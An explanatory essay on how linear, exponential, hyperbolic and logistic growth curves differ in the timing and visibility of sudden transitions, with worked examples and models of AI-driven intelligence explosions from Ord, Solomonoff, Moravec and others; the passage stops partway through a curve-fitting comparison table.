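# How exponential and hyperbolic growth models predict the timing and visibility of sudden transitions

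## What is being asked, and the curves involved

A growth curve is a formula for how a quantity changes over time. Demographers fit growth curves to population, economists to output, engineers to the price of solar panels and the speed of chips, and AI researchers to the abilities of successive systems. They then extend the curves to predict when something will happen. Most of this work uses linear, exponential, hyperbolic or logistic curves. These four can look nearly the same over a short record, but when extended they give very different dates for a large change and very different amounts of warning before it.

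Suppose a technological transition is five years away. A transition here means either a change to much faster growth or the crossing of a capability threshold with large effects. What would a person living in those last years, the run-up, see in recent economic statistics, prices, test scores and the look of the streets, and would someone fifty years from a transition see anything different? If both would see much the same thing, neither can learn much about when the transition will come from how ordinary the present looks.

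### The four curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: y = y₀ + k·t, where y₀ is the starting value and k is the amount added per period. A bath under a running tap fills this way. Linear growth plots as a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the curve climbs quickly and then flattens, because a fixed addition is a shrinking percentage of the total. Forecasters who use linear extrapolation, which adds the same absolute amount each year as recent years added, assume this curve whether or not they realize it.

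Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time: y = y₀·e^(g·t), where g is the growth rate. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way if the owner leaves the interest in the account. An exponential curve gets steeper and steeper on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the choice of axis strongly affects what a reader notices. Moore's law, for example, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, counts about 33 doublings over roughly fifty years. On an ordinary axis that fits all 33, the first thirty take up only the bottom eighth of the chart.

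That squashed early stretch makes an exponential seem to take off at the right-hand edge of any chart. The writer Kevin Kelly noted in *The Technium* that the apparent moment of takeoff is always "just about now". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that to someone on the curve it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If the chart is redrawn ten years later with a taller axis, the bend appears ten years further along, so a visible bend on an ordinary axis doesn't show that anything has changed.

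In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case is y = K/(T − t), where K is a constant and T a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and y grows without limit. A ping-pong ball bouncing on a table is a familiar example. If each bounce lasts nine-tenths as long as the one before, then at the start of any bounce the time left until the tapping ends is ten times the length of that bounce, so the number of taps per second rises in inverse proportion to the time remaining. A real ball comes to rest instead of bouncing infinitely often before a definite moment, as an ideal ball would. On an ordinary axis, a hyperbola looks nearly flat for a long time and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic axis it still bends upward, whereas an exponential is straight, so the two can be distinguished with enough data.

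Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K: dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K), where dy/dt is the amount added per unit of time. A rumour spreads through a school roughly like this, quickly while most pupils have not heard it and slowly once few are left to tell. The curve is S-shaped on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it starts as a nearly straight line and bends into a plateau. The term in brackets slows growth, but it has so little effect early on that measurements taken then look exponential. When y is 1% of K, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of k, and at 10% it is still 90%.

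### Growth rate, doubling time and the feedback exponent

The growth rate g is the percentage increase per unit of time at a given moment, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. An exponential has a constant doubling time of about 0.69/g, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles about every ten years.

One equation covers three of the four curves, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out:

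dy/dt = c·y^(1+ε)

Here c is a constant and ε is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = c·y^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. Any positive value gives hyperbolic growth. If ε is 1, doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate; if ε is 0.5, the quantity has to quadruple to double its growth rate. A value of −1 gives linear growth, and values between −1 and zero give curves that grow faster than linearly but eventually fall behind every exponential.

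The time until the formula becomes infinite is the sum of the times that each small increase takes, from today's value to infinity. When ε is zero or negative, the total is infinite. When ε is positive, the later increases take so little time that the total is finite, and the singularity date is 1/(ε·g) from today, where g is today's growth rate. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a well-known case, which Ord retells, where computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

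When doubling times shrink, the term "doubling time" also becomes ambiguous, because it can mean either the time a doubling would take at the current growth rate or the time it actually takes. In Solomonoff's example, the growth rate starts at 25% a year. At that constant rate the quantity would double in about 2.8 years, but it actually doubles in two. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* how much this ambiguity can change a forecast. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and set ε to 0.39, a value they use for illustration only. The formula becomes infinite after 16.65 months if the 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the starting moment, and after 19 months if it is the time the first doubling actually takes. They add that when progress comes in lumps, a rate computed from the average rise of the quantity differs from one computed from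 the average rise of its logarithm.

Hardly anyone reads a singularity date as a forecast of infinity. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field believes the quantity will really become infinite, and treats the date as a marker: some force missing from the model must take over before then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, expect frictions to bring growth rates down long before the date, which turns the hyperbola into the lower part of an S-curve. The best-known singularity date, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot derived from world population in 1960, was 13 November 2026, and it has passed with the population still finite. (In popular writing "the singularity" means something looser, roughly the time when AI surpasses people, and needs no infinite quantity at all.)

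Super-exponential growth is a wider class than hyperbolic growth and includes every curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. A rising rate does not by itself imply a singularity date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continues, the doubling time shrinks towards zero but never reaches it at any finite date, so the quantity stays finite.

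Finally, a claim that progress is exponential means little unless we know the scale on which progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord points out, so it is equally correct to say that the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues point out that the computing power behind AI may grow exponentially while its abilities grow only linearly, if each further gain in ability requires multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor.

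### Three ways to look like the present

Someone who says the world looks much as it did a few years ago could mean any of three things, and one of them can easily be true while another is false.

It can be about the level of a quantity, for example that world output, or the best AI system's score on some test, is close to what it was.

It can be about the growth rate. Savings that earn 5% a year grow at the same rate every year, though the balance doubles in about fourteen years. It is easy to mistake a steady growth rate for a stable world. Cold Takes' *This can't go on* applies this point to the economy, where growth of a few per cent a year has lasted for many generations and feels normal, although growth sped up over all of earlier history to reach that rate.

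The question can also be about effects on daily life. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" but acknowledged that robots were not yet walking the streets. In July 2026 he went further and said that we are now in the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark along with a reply from Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who did not accept it because the AI systems were still pursuing tasks that people had set. Both men were looking at the same events, and nothing about ordinary life that month could have settled their disagreement.

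A technology's effects may also fail to show up in economic statistics. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and US productivity growth took another decade to pick up. Stephen Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, finds the same gap today. Messer, who runs an AI company and has an interest in the answer, expects the gap to close within five to eight years. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, is less sure that it must close. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports his view that the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. If he is right, flat output figures would be weak evidence about the present and even weaker evidence about the years ahead.

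### Steepening and jumping

People use "sudden" for two different events. In the first, a smooth curve becomes steep. The quantity follows the same rule throughout, and the change feels abrupt only because much of it happens in a short time. The second is a jump, or discontinuity, in which the quantity leaves its previous trend with a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

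*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence from the time of GPT-4, argues that change can be very fast without any jump. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a system can run a vast number of copies at once. The post estimates that if a future system matched the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff could grow from hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions. Progress would then be extremely fast, though each step would still follow from the last. The factor of 100,000 is a rough estimate, and more researchers do not produce proportionally more results, but the argument that continuous progress can be fast does not depend on that figure.

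The usual example of a jump is the atomic bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, uses it in the debate over AI takeoff (how quickly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it). He argues that a country either has an atomic bomb or does not, and that no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning.

The distinction matters for warning, because an observer with good enough measurements could in principle detect steepening in a curve's past values. Past values don't warn of a jump in this way. At best, they show how often things of this kind have jumped before.

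In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because observers seldom measure the quantity that matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can gauge it only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. Less than two and a half years after the start of that year, the AI begins the year that takes it from 66 to 200, and everything in society changes. The underlying growth is exponential throughout, but anyone watching its effects would think there had been a jump.

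### Why forecasters of AI care

People often argue that large change is far off because little seems to be changing now. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts a sudden explosion of AI abilities soon, partly because there is no sign of acceleration. Naam also cites an estimate that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economist John Quiggin (2026) argues from daily life rather than growth rates in *The Singularity has been postponed*, which republishes a book review from 2005. Quiggin recalls that the book took six weeks to arrive from America, as it would have by steamship a century earlier, and that technical change outside computing had "slowed to a crawl". The slow delivery is good evidence that fast progress in computing had not spread to other sectors, but little evidence of how fast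 computing itself was moving or what it might do next.

On the other side, PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, likened talk of an AI slowdown to commentary in early 2020, when many public figures failed to extrapolate the spread of Covid-19. The comparison is persuasive if AI is also growing exponentially, which is the point in dispute. Epidemics also run out of people to infect, so the same example shows that exponential growth ends.

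Both sides infer how much time is left from what they see, and the strength of that inference depends on the growth curve. Calm is evidence that a transition is far off only to the extent that a nearby transition would make calm less likely. Suppose the world would look calm in nine out of ten cases if a transition were five years away, and in every case if it were fifty years away. Seeing calm should then multiply the odds in favour of the later date by 10/9, which barely changes them. If the world would look calm in only one out of ten cases with a transition five years away, seeing calm should multiply those odds by ten.

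The much-discussed possibility of an intelligence explosion makes these odds especially hard to judge. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define such an explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They describe it as a break from the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years, so a steady record up to now is only weak evidence against one. They also warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, in which case the public record would understate the change.

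Three kinds of evidence can help us choose between the curves. Estimates of world population and of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) go back thousands of years and can show whether growth rates rose with size. But the early figures are too rough and too far apart in time to show what happened in the last few years before a change. The shifts to farming and to industry are actual changes in growth rate, but there are only two. Records of individual technologies, such as ships and chips, are more plentiful and often yearly. They can show how smoothly the costs and performance of those technologies change and how often they jump, but they don't cover whole economies.

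Measurements of AI systems come closest to what people want to forecast, but they span only a few years and use scales that researchers had to invent. Mathematical models show what would follow from a given strength of feedback and how much data an observer would need to detect it, but the actual strength has to be measured. Experiments on how people continue a series of numbers are relevant because someone still has to recognise any warning the record contains.

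## What each curve implies about the years before a threshold

Suppose an index of computing power, output or machine skill is at 10 today and growing 10% a year, and that a transition comes when it reaches 100.

If growth is linear, the index gains one point a year (10% of its starting value of 10) and takes 90 years to reach 100. If growth is exponential, it takes about 23 years when the 10% compounds continuously, or about 24 when it compounds once a year. If growth is hyperbolic with a feedback exponent of 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the index doubles, and the index t years from today is 100/(10 − t). It then reaches 100 after nine years, one year before the singularity date.

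Looking back from the threshold, the last few years were very different on the three curves:

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 100 | 90 | 23 | 9 |
| Level five years before | 95 | 61 | 17 |
| Level two years before | 98 | 82 | 33 |
| Level one year before | 99 | 90 | 50 |
| Growth rate five years before | 1.1% | 10% | 17% |
| Growth rate one year before | 1.0% | 10% | 50% |

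On the straight line, people five years before the transition already live in a world very close to the one after it. On the hyperbola, more than nine-tenths of the rise is still to come at five years, and more than half at one year. So the more explosive the curve, the more the level before the transition resembles today's. Most of the warning on the hyperbola comes from the growth rate, which rises from 10% to 17% five years before the transition and 50% one year before.

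If growth is hyperbolic, a forecaster who expects milder growth will greatly overestimate the time left before the transition, though by less each year. Today a linear extrapolation puts the transition 90 years away. Four years later, with the index at 17, the transition is five years away, but repeating the previous year's gain every year gives 35 years, and holding the current growth rate fixed gives about 11. The linear estimate has fallen by 55 years in four years, which is a sign that the method is failing.

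The comparison changes little if all three curves take the same time to reach the threshold, instead of having the same growth rate today. If all three go from 10 to a threshold of 100 in nine years, then five years before the threshold the line is at 50, the exponential at 28 and the hyperbola at 17.

### The time left on a hyperbola

A hyperbola reaches its singularity 1/(ε·g) years from today, where g is the current growth rate. The growth rate at any time is g = c·y^ε, so a small percentage rise in y raises g by ε times that percentage. Since y grows at the rate g, g grows at the rate ε·g, which means dg/dt = ε·g². The quantity 1/g is the number of years the index would take to double if it kept adding the same amount each year. Its rate of change is −(1/g²)·(dg/dt) = −ε, so it falls by ε every year and reaches zero after 1/(ε·g) years, when the growth rate becomes infinite.

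In the worked example 1/g starts at ten years and falls by one year per year. For a quantity that grows 3% a year today, 1/g is about 33 years, and the outcome depends heavily on ε:

| Feedback exponent ε | Years to the singularity date | Years to grow tenfold | Share of the time left that each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | never | 77 | none |
| 0.1 | 333 | 69 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 133 | 58 | 16% |
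| 0.5 | 67 | 46 | 29% |
| 1 | 33 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 75% |

The time to grow tenfold is (1 − 10^(−ε))/(ε·g), which varies much less with ε than the singularity date does. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1 brings the singularity date 300 years closer but the tenfold point only 39 years closer. When feedback is weak, a hyperbola stays close to an exponential for a long time, and its singularity date has little bearing on when it reaches ten times today's level.

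The roboticist Hans Moravec found the weak-feedback case surprising. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he wrote the exponent 1 + ε as (n+1)/n, set the initial quantity and initial growth rate to 1, and got the solution (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. This is the 1/(ε·g) formula with ε = 1/n and g = 1. The singularity comes later as n increases, but it disappears only as n approaches infinity, where the solution becomes the ordinary exponential e^t.

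The last column of the table concerns doublings. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes the same fraction of the remaining time, 1 − 2^(−ε), so the doublings get shorter. With ε = 1 the fraction is one half, and the index goes from 10 to 20 in five years, from 20 to 40 in two and a half, and from 40 to 80 in one and a quarter. In this case, anyone who sees the index double and waits for another doubling before acting uses up half of the remaining time, however early or late they start waiting.

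### Why an exponential has no knee

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil's book of that name, argues that exponential curves have no knee, because the position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the axis.

The apparent "knee" of an exponential moves when the vertical axis changes because rescaling the curve is equivalent to shifting it in time. After a further s years, e^(g·t) becomes e^(g·s)·e^(g·t), which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Any stretch of the curve therefore matches any other stretch of the same length once the vertical axis is adjusted. On a square chart fifty years wide, with a vertical axis from 0 to 100, the exponential from the worked example climbs at 45 degrees, a natural place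 to see a bend, when the index is at 20, seven years from now. If the axis runs to 1,000, the same curve climbs at 45 degrees when the index is at 200, thirty years from now, so the apparent knee is 23 years later.

Logistic and hyperbolic curves do have landmarks whose dates stay the same when the axis scale changes. A logistic curve has a midpoint, where yearly additions peak, and a hyperbola has a singularity date. If ε is known, the growth rate alone gives the time left until the singularity.

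In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agrees that a network's growth from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million looks identical to its earlier doublings, especially on a logarithmic plot, but he argues that the later doublings did far more to change the world. This makes more sense as a claim about consequences than about the curve's shape. He may well be right, but then the turning point comes from how people use the network and how many of them it reaches, and studying the curve alone will not locate it.

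### Sudden effects from steady growth

Effects can arrive suddenly even if growth never speeds up, as long as they depend on crossing a threshold. Suppose the index follows the exponential and measures a machine's ability at some job. Suppose also that the machine's odds of doing the job properly triple every year, and are even when the index reaches 100. The index and the success rate then look like this:

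| Years from the threshold | −10 | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 37 | 61 | 82 | 90 | 100 | 111 | 122 | 165 |
| Success rate | 0.002% | 0.4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |

The success rate rises from 10% to 90% in four years, while the index keeps growing at 10% a year and gains about half in total. Ten years before the threshold, the machine succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts, so it scores zero on any ordinary test, as it would have the year before. An employer who checks only whether the machine can do the job sees no progress for nearly two decades, although measuring the odds of success, or the index behind them, would show steady progress the whole time.

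Success rate here follows an S-curve as ability rises, and how sudden the change feels depends on how steep the curve is. If the odds of success rose by 30% a year instead of tripling, the success rate would take about 17 years to climb from 10% to 90%, and the change would feel gradual.

Chess is a real case with a fairly gentle link between playing strength and results. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports no jump in the best program's Elo rating worth more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018, though one in 2008 was worth four. The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that machines took around 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. Most people remember the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006,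 by 2902 to 2851. If the two rating lists are comparable, a lead of 51 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 57%, which is a small advantage even though it made a machine the best player in the world.

Anders Sandberg (2009) calls the general pattern "linear takeover" in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start while human intelligence stays the same. People notice differences near their own level far more easily than differences well below it, so machines seem stuck for a long time and then seem to overtake humans suddenly, even though they improve at a constant rate.

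Sandberg finds a similar crossing in an economic model by Robin Hanson, in which the price of machines that can replace people falls steadily. While these machines cost more than workers, firms buy ordinary computers, which make workers more productive and tend to raise demand for skilled labour. Once the machines cost less, firms switch to them, wages fall along with computer prices, and the economy begins to grow at least ten times as fast as before. The switch could take only a few years. Technical progress doesn't have to speed up for this to happen, because the suddenness comes entirely from the price of the machines falling below the cost of workers.

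### What it takes to reach infinity

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, its singularity. Many other formulas also have a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord works out which of them reach infinity in finite time, starting from the general equation dy/dt = f(y), where f can be any function that stays above zero.

The singularity date is again the sum of the times that all the small rises take. A small rise dy takes dy/f(y), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the driver's speed, so the total from today's level y₀ is:

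T = ∫ dy/f(y), from y₀ to ∞

The quantity becomes infinite at T if its doubling times add up to a finite total, and never does otherwise. For f(y) = c·y^(1+ε), the total is 1/(ε·g). An exponential has infinitely many doublings of equal length, so its total is infinite.

The condition depends on the whole range of f. A singularity can still occur after a period of weak feedback if later feedback is strong enough, and it may not occur even after a period of strong feedback. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, nobody can confirm or exclude an explosion by measuring the strength of feedback over a limited range. Such measurements provide some evidence, but it would be limited even without noise.

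Ord considers a narrow family of formulas between the exponential and the hyperbola neglected. The simplest is dy/dt = y·log y. Its proportional growth rate is log y, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(y·log y) is log(log y), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is no singularity date. The solution is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially.

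This curve fits the worked example if the right-hand side of its equation is multiplied by a constant that makes today's growth rate 10%. The index then grows from 10 to 100 in 16 years, and reaches 10,000 after 32 years and 100 million after 48. Five years before the threshold, it is at 41 and growing 16% a year. One year before, it is at 82 and growing 19% a year. At both points, its level and growth rate are between those of the exponential and the hyperbola.

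Ord suggests one way growth could follow such a specific formula. If y is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log y, perhaps because they learn a little from one another, then their total contribution is proportional to y·log y. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil made a similar argument about networks, assuming that their value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users. But small changes can move growth out of this narrow range. Moravec found in his 2003 note that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back, and Ord accepts that duplicated effort or a growing shortage of easy ideas could slow growth instead.

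Whether a formula has a singularity is a poor guide to when it will pass a given threshold. A hyperbola with ε = 0.1 that starts at 10, growing 10% a year, reaches its singularity after 100 years and passes 100 after about 21. The double exponential has no singularity but passes 100 almost five years sooner.

Some formulas are more abrupt than any hyperbola. If dy/dt rises exponentially with y, the index grows more slowly than any hyperbola with the same singularity date but becomes infinite on that date too, so even more of its rise falls in the last moments. One version starts at 10, grows 10% a year today and has its singularity date in ten years. A year before it reaches 100, the index is at 33 and growing about 30% a year, and a week before, it is at 72. A year before its own threshold, the hyperbola is at 50 and growing 50% a year, so its level and growth rate both give more warning.

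### Loops that take time

All of these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a research team has to build a better machine before that machine can help with the next one, and the generation time is the length of one such cycle. Ord compares this feedback to the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length, too short for people to hear separately. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

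With a fixed generation time, growth follows y(n+1) = y(n) + f(y(n)), where y(n) is the quantity after n generations. However strong the feedback, the quantity cannot become infinite in finite time, because any finite period contains only finitely many generations and each adds a finite amount.

The worked hyperbola grows more slowly when each trip around the loop takes one year and its gains become available only at the end. The index rises from 10 to 11, then 12.2, 13.7 and so on. It reaches 43 at year nine, when the continuous version reaches 100, and 61 at year ten, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It is just below 100 at year 11, jumps to 197 at year 12, and reaches about 580, 4,000 and 160,000 in the next three years. The delay postpones the threshold by three years and removes the singularity, but growth is still abrupt from year 12 to year 15. In general, a formula that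 gives a hyperbola in continuous time gives something like a double exponential when each trip takes a fixed time.

The doubling time in this example shrinks towards zero even though the generation time stays at one year, because each generation multiplies the index by more than the last. Ord therefore wants researchers to track the two separately. A falling doubling time means that growth is super-exponential, but researchers need the generation time to tell whether a singularity is possible.

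The next step in Ord's analysis lets each trip take a different length of time. His theorem is that the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two things are both true:

- The lengths of all the trips add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the trips add up to infinity.

For infinitely many trips to fit before a fixed date, the time each one takes has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total stays finite. If the trips take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them take one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes any number of years, so only finitely many fit before any date.

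A process that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. Ord gives an example in which the nth trip around a loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies y by 2^y, yet there is no singularity. In a second loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to y, and there is a singularity after about 100 years. For anyone interested in a threshold at y = 100, warning of the first loop would still be much more useful. The theorem is about whether a process reaches infinity in finite time, and a process can grow extremely fast without doing so.

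Real feedback loops vary widely in how long they take. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* compares three loops for AI and finds that lags are shortest in software, where a new model must be trained, and longest in chip production, where factories must be built. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the program around it, to decades, for a new method of printing chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops advance too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily mean the next will take less time.

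### Solomonoff's and Moravec's loops

In the simplest loop that meets both conditions, computers design faster computers, with doublings that take two years, one year, half a year and so on. Ord attributes this example to Ray Solomonoff, but the sequence seems to owe more to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Papworth's *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*. Yudkowsky counted from the moment when AI reaches human ability and, using the figures current at the time, put the end of the series in 2021.

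The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out is less tidy and more informative. It starts when a dollar buys twice as much computing power every four years and when machines with the ability of a human researcher already exist. Let c be the combined size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with people alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then:

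dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = A·c

Spending adds machine researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computers get cheaper. The larger research community then makes computers get cheaper faster. The constant A is set so that the doubling time is four years when all the researchers are human. When there are as many machine researchers as human ones, c reaches 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

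In Solomonoff's model, the research community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. This takes 4.6 years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. It takes 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback, not the budget.

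Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations must break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. But in the equations, most of that growth comes at the very end. An observer halfway through would have seen only a useful expansion of computer science. The community is about 2.3 times its original size five years before the singularity date and about 11.5 times one year before, and it passes 100 times about six weeks before.

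In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modeled people gradually handing over the production of knowledge to machines. He assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all of it, in proportion to their speed, speed follows the hyperbola −1/t, where t is negative and reaches zero at the singularity date. Moravec noted that this curve "might be mistaken for exponential" for part of its course.

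The transition is even harder to spot in his more realistic version, in which people keep working at their old pace and machines add to their efforts. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then ten years before the singularity date, speed is growing only 3% faster than it would with people alone. Five years before, it is growing 21% faster, so the doubling time at the current rate has fallen from 24 months to 20. One year before, the doubling time is seven months. On a pure hyperbola, the growth rate rises throughout and gives some warning from the start. Here it stays almost flat while machines do only a small part of the work, so the long exponential stretch gives very little information about what follows.

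These loops make the large assumption that research speeds up in step with computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving engineers at the chip company Intel much slower or much faster computers. He guessed that the doubling time of Moore's law would change from eighteen months to only nineteen or seventeen, since computing power was not what limited the engineers. This objection is strong when computers are tools for people but much weaker when they do the research themselves, though even then they would have to wait for experiments and factories. Moravec thought his own assumption about knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic". When he weakened it so that computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, his model still produced a singularity. When he made computing power proportional to knowledge, progress became exponential again.

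### Ceilings

Hyperbolic growth has to stop before its singularity date. Ord finds it especially likely that it would be stopped by a minimum generation time, the shortest time one cycle of improvement can take. If each cycle improves the system by the same percentage, the growth rate climbs while automation shortens the cycles, then settles at a much higher value once they can't get any shorter. Growth would go from a slow exponential to a super-exponential stretch to a fast exponential. It would bend into an S-curve only later, as the system neared its limits.

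Limits of this kind may hardly affect the date of a threshold. If the growth rate in the worked example cannot exceed 50% a year, the hyperbola becomes an exponential when the index reaches 50, and the index reaches 100 after 9.4 years instead of 9. A 20% limit has a larger effect because it applies once the index reaches 20, which moves the date to 13 years. Ord notes that AI that made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year, even without any lasting change in the curve's shape. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

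Adding a braking term to the hyperbola, as in the logistic curve, puts a ceiling on the level of the index. With a ceiling of 1,000, the index passes 100 after 9.2 years, only about three months later than without the ceiling. It then goes from 100 to 900 in the next 16 months and levels off. With a ceiling of 80, it never reaches 100, yet when the index is at 17 its growth rate is 13%, against 17% without the ceiling, a difference that is easy to miss in real data.

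In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve. He takes Kurzweil's "knee" to be the point where an S-curve begins to fall away from its exponential, and concludes that only about one further factor of ten would remain. That figure follows from his definition, because the braking term becomes noticeable at roughly a tenth of the ceiling, but it doesn't show whether a particular technology has reached that point. Growth by a further factor of ten would also be enough for the worked example.

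Growth across a field can also continue after one technology reaches its limit. Sandberg describes work by Meyer and Vallee, who found that long-run growth in fields such as power and speed was faster than exponential and was made up of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. He also reviews a model of cities in which growth accelerates toward a singularity until resources run short, and the city then collapses unless an innovation resets the limits. Each reset delays collapse for less time than the one before, so innovations have to come faster and faster.

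Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a machine fails on 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is then 10 today, 100 after nine years and infinite after ten, which is the hyperbola of the worked example. The failure rate falls in a straight line to zero, at which point the machine is perfectly reliable at those tasks but may still be bad at others. Someone tracking the failure rate can see the date coming years ahead. The date is harder to see from the number of tasks per failure, which looks almost flat for years before rising steeply.

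Because infinite values are usually impossible, some growth economists reject formulas that produce them, and a few have argued that only exponential growth of knowledge is plausible. Sandberg answers that a model can be useful without holding forever, and that Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinities in places. A formula should be judged by how well it fits recorded growth.

For a hyperbola, though, fitting well over a wide range of levels is very different from fitting well over a long time. The worked index takes nine years to rise from 10 to 100, about eleven months to reach 1,000, and another 33 days to reach 10,000. If growth hits a limit at 10,000, the formula will have held over a thousandfold rise and failed only in the last few days before its singularity date. Ord likewise says that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, though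 not necessarily at a lower level. Annual publication of the index would give ten figures from 10 to 100, counting today's, and none between 100 and 1,000.

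## How early acceleration can be told from steady growth

A hyperbola and an exponential differ most in their final stretch, so a forecaster who has only the early figures may be unable to tell which curve they belong to. Suppose the worked index really follows the hyperbola and stands at 10, 11.1, 12.5, 14.3 and 16.7 in years 0 to 4. A statistical office measures it with errors of up to about 3% and publishes 10.2, 11.1, 12.9, 14.2 and 16.3. An analyst who doesn't know the true curve then tries four candidates:

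| | Line | Exponential | Hyperbola (ε = 1) | S-curve with a ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest miss on the five figures | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Forecast for year 5 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
| Forecast for year 9 | 24 | 29 | 70 | 25 |
| Year in which the index reaches 100 | 59 | 19 | 9.5 | never |

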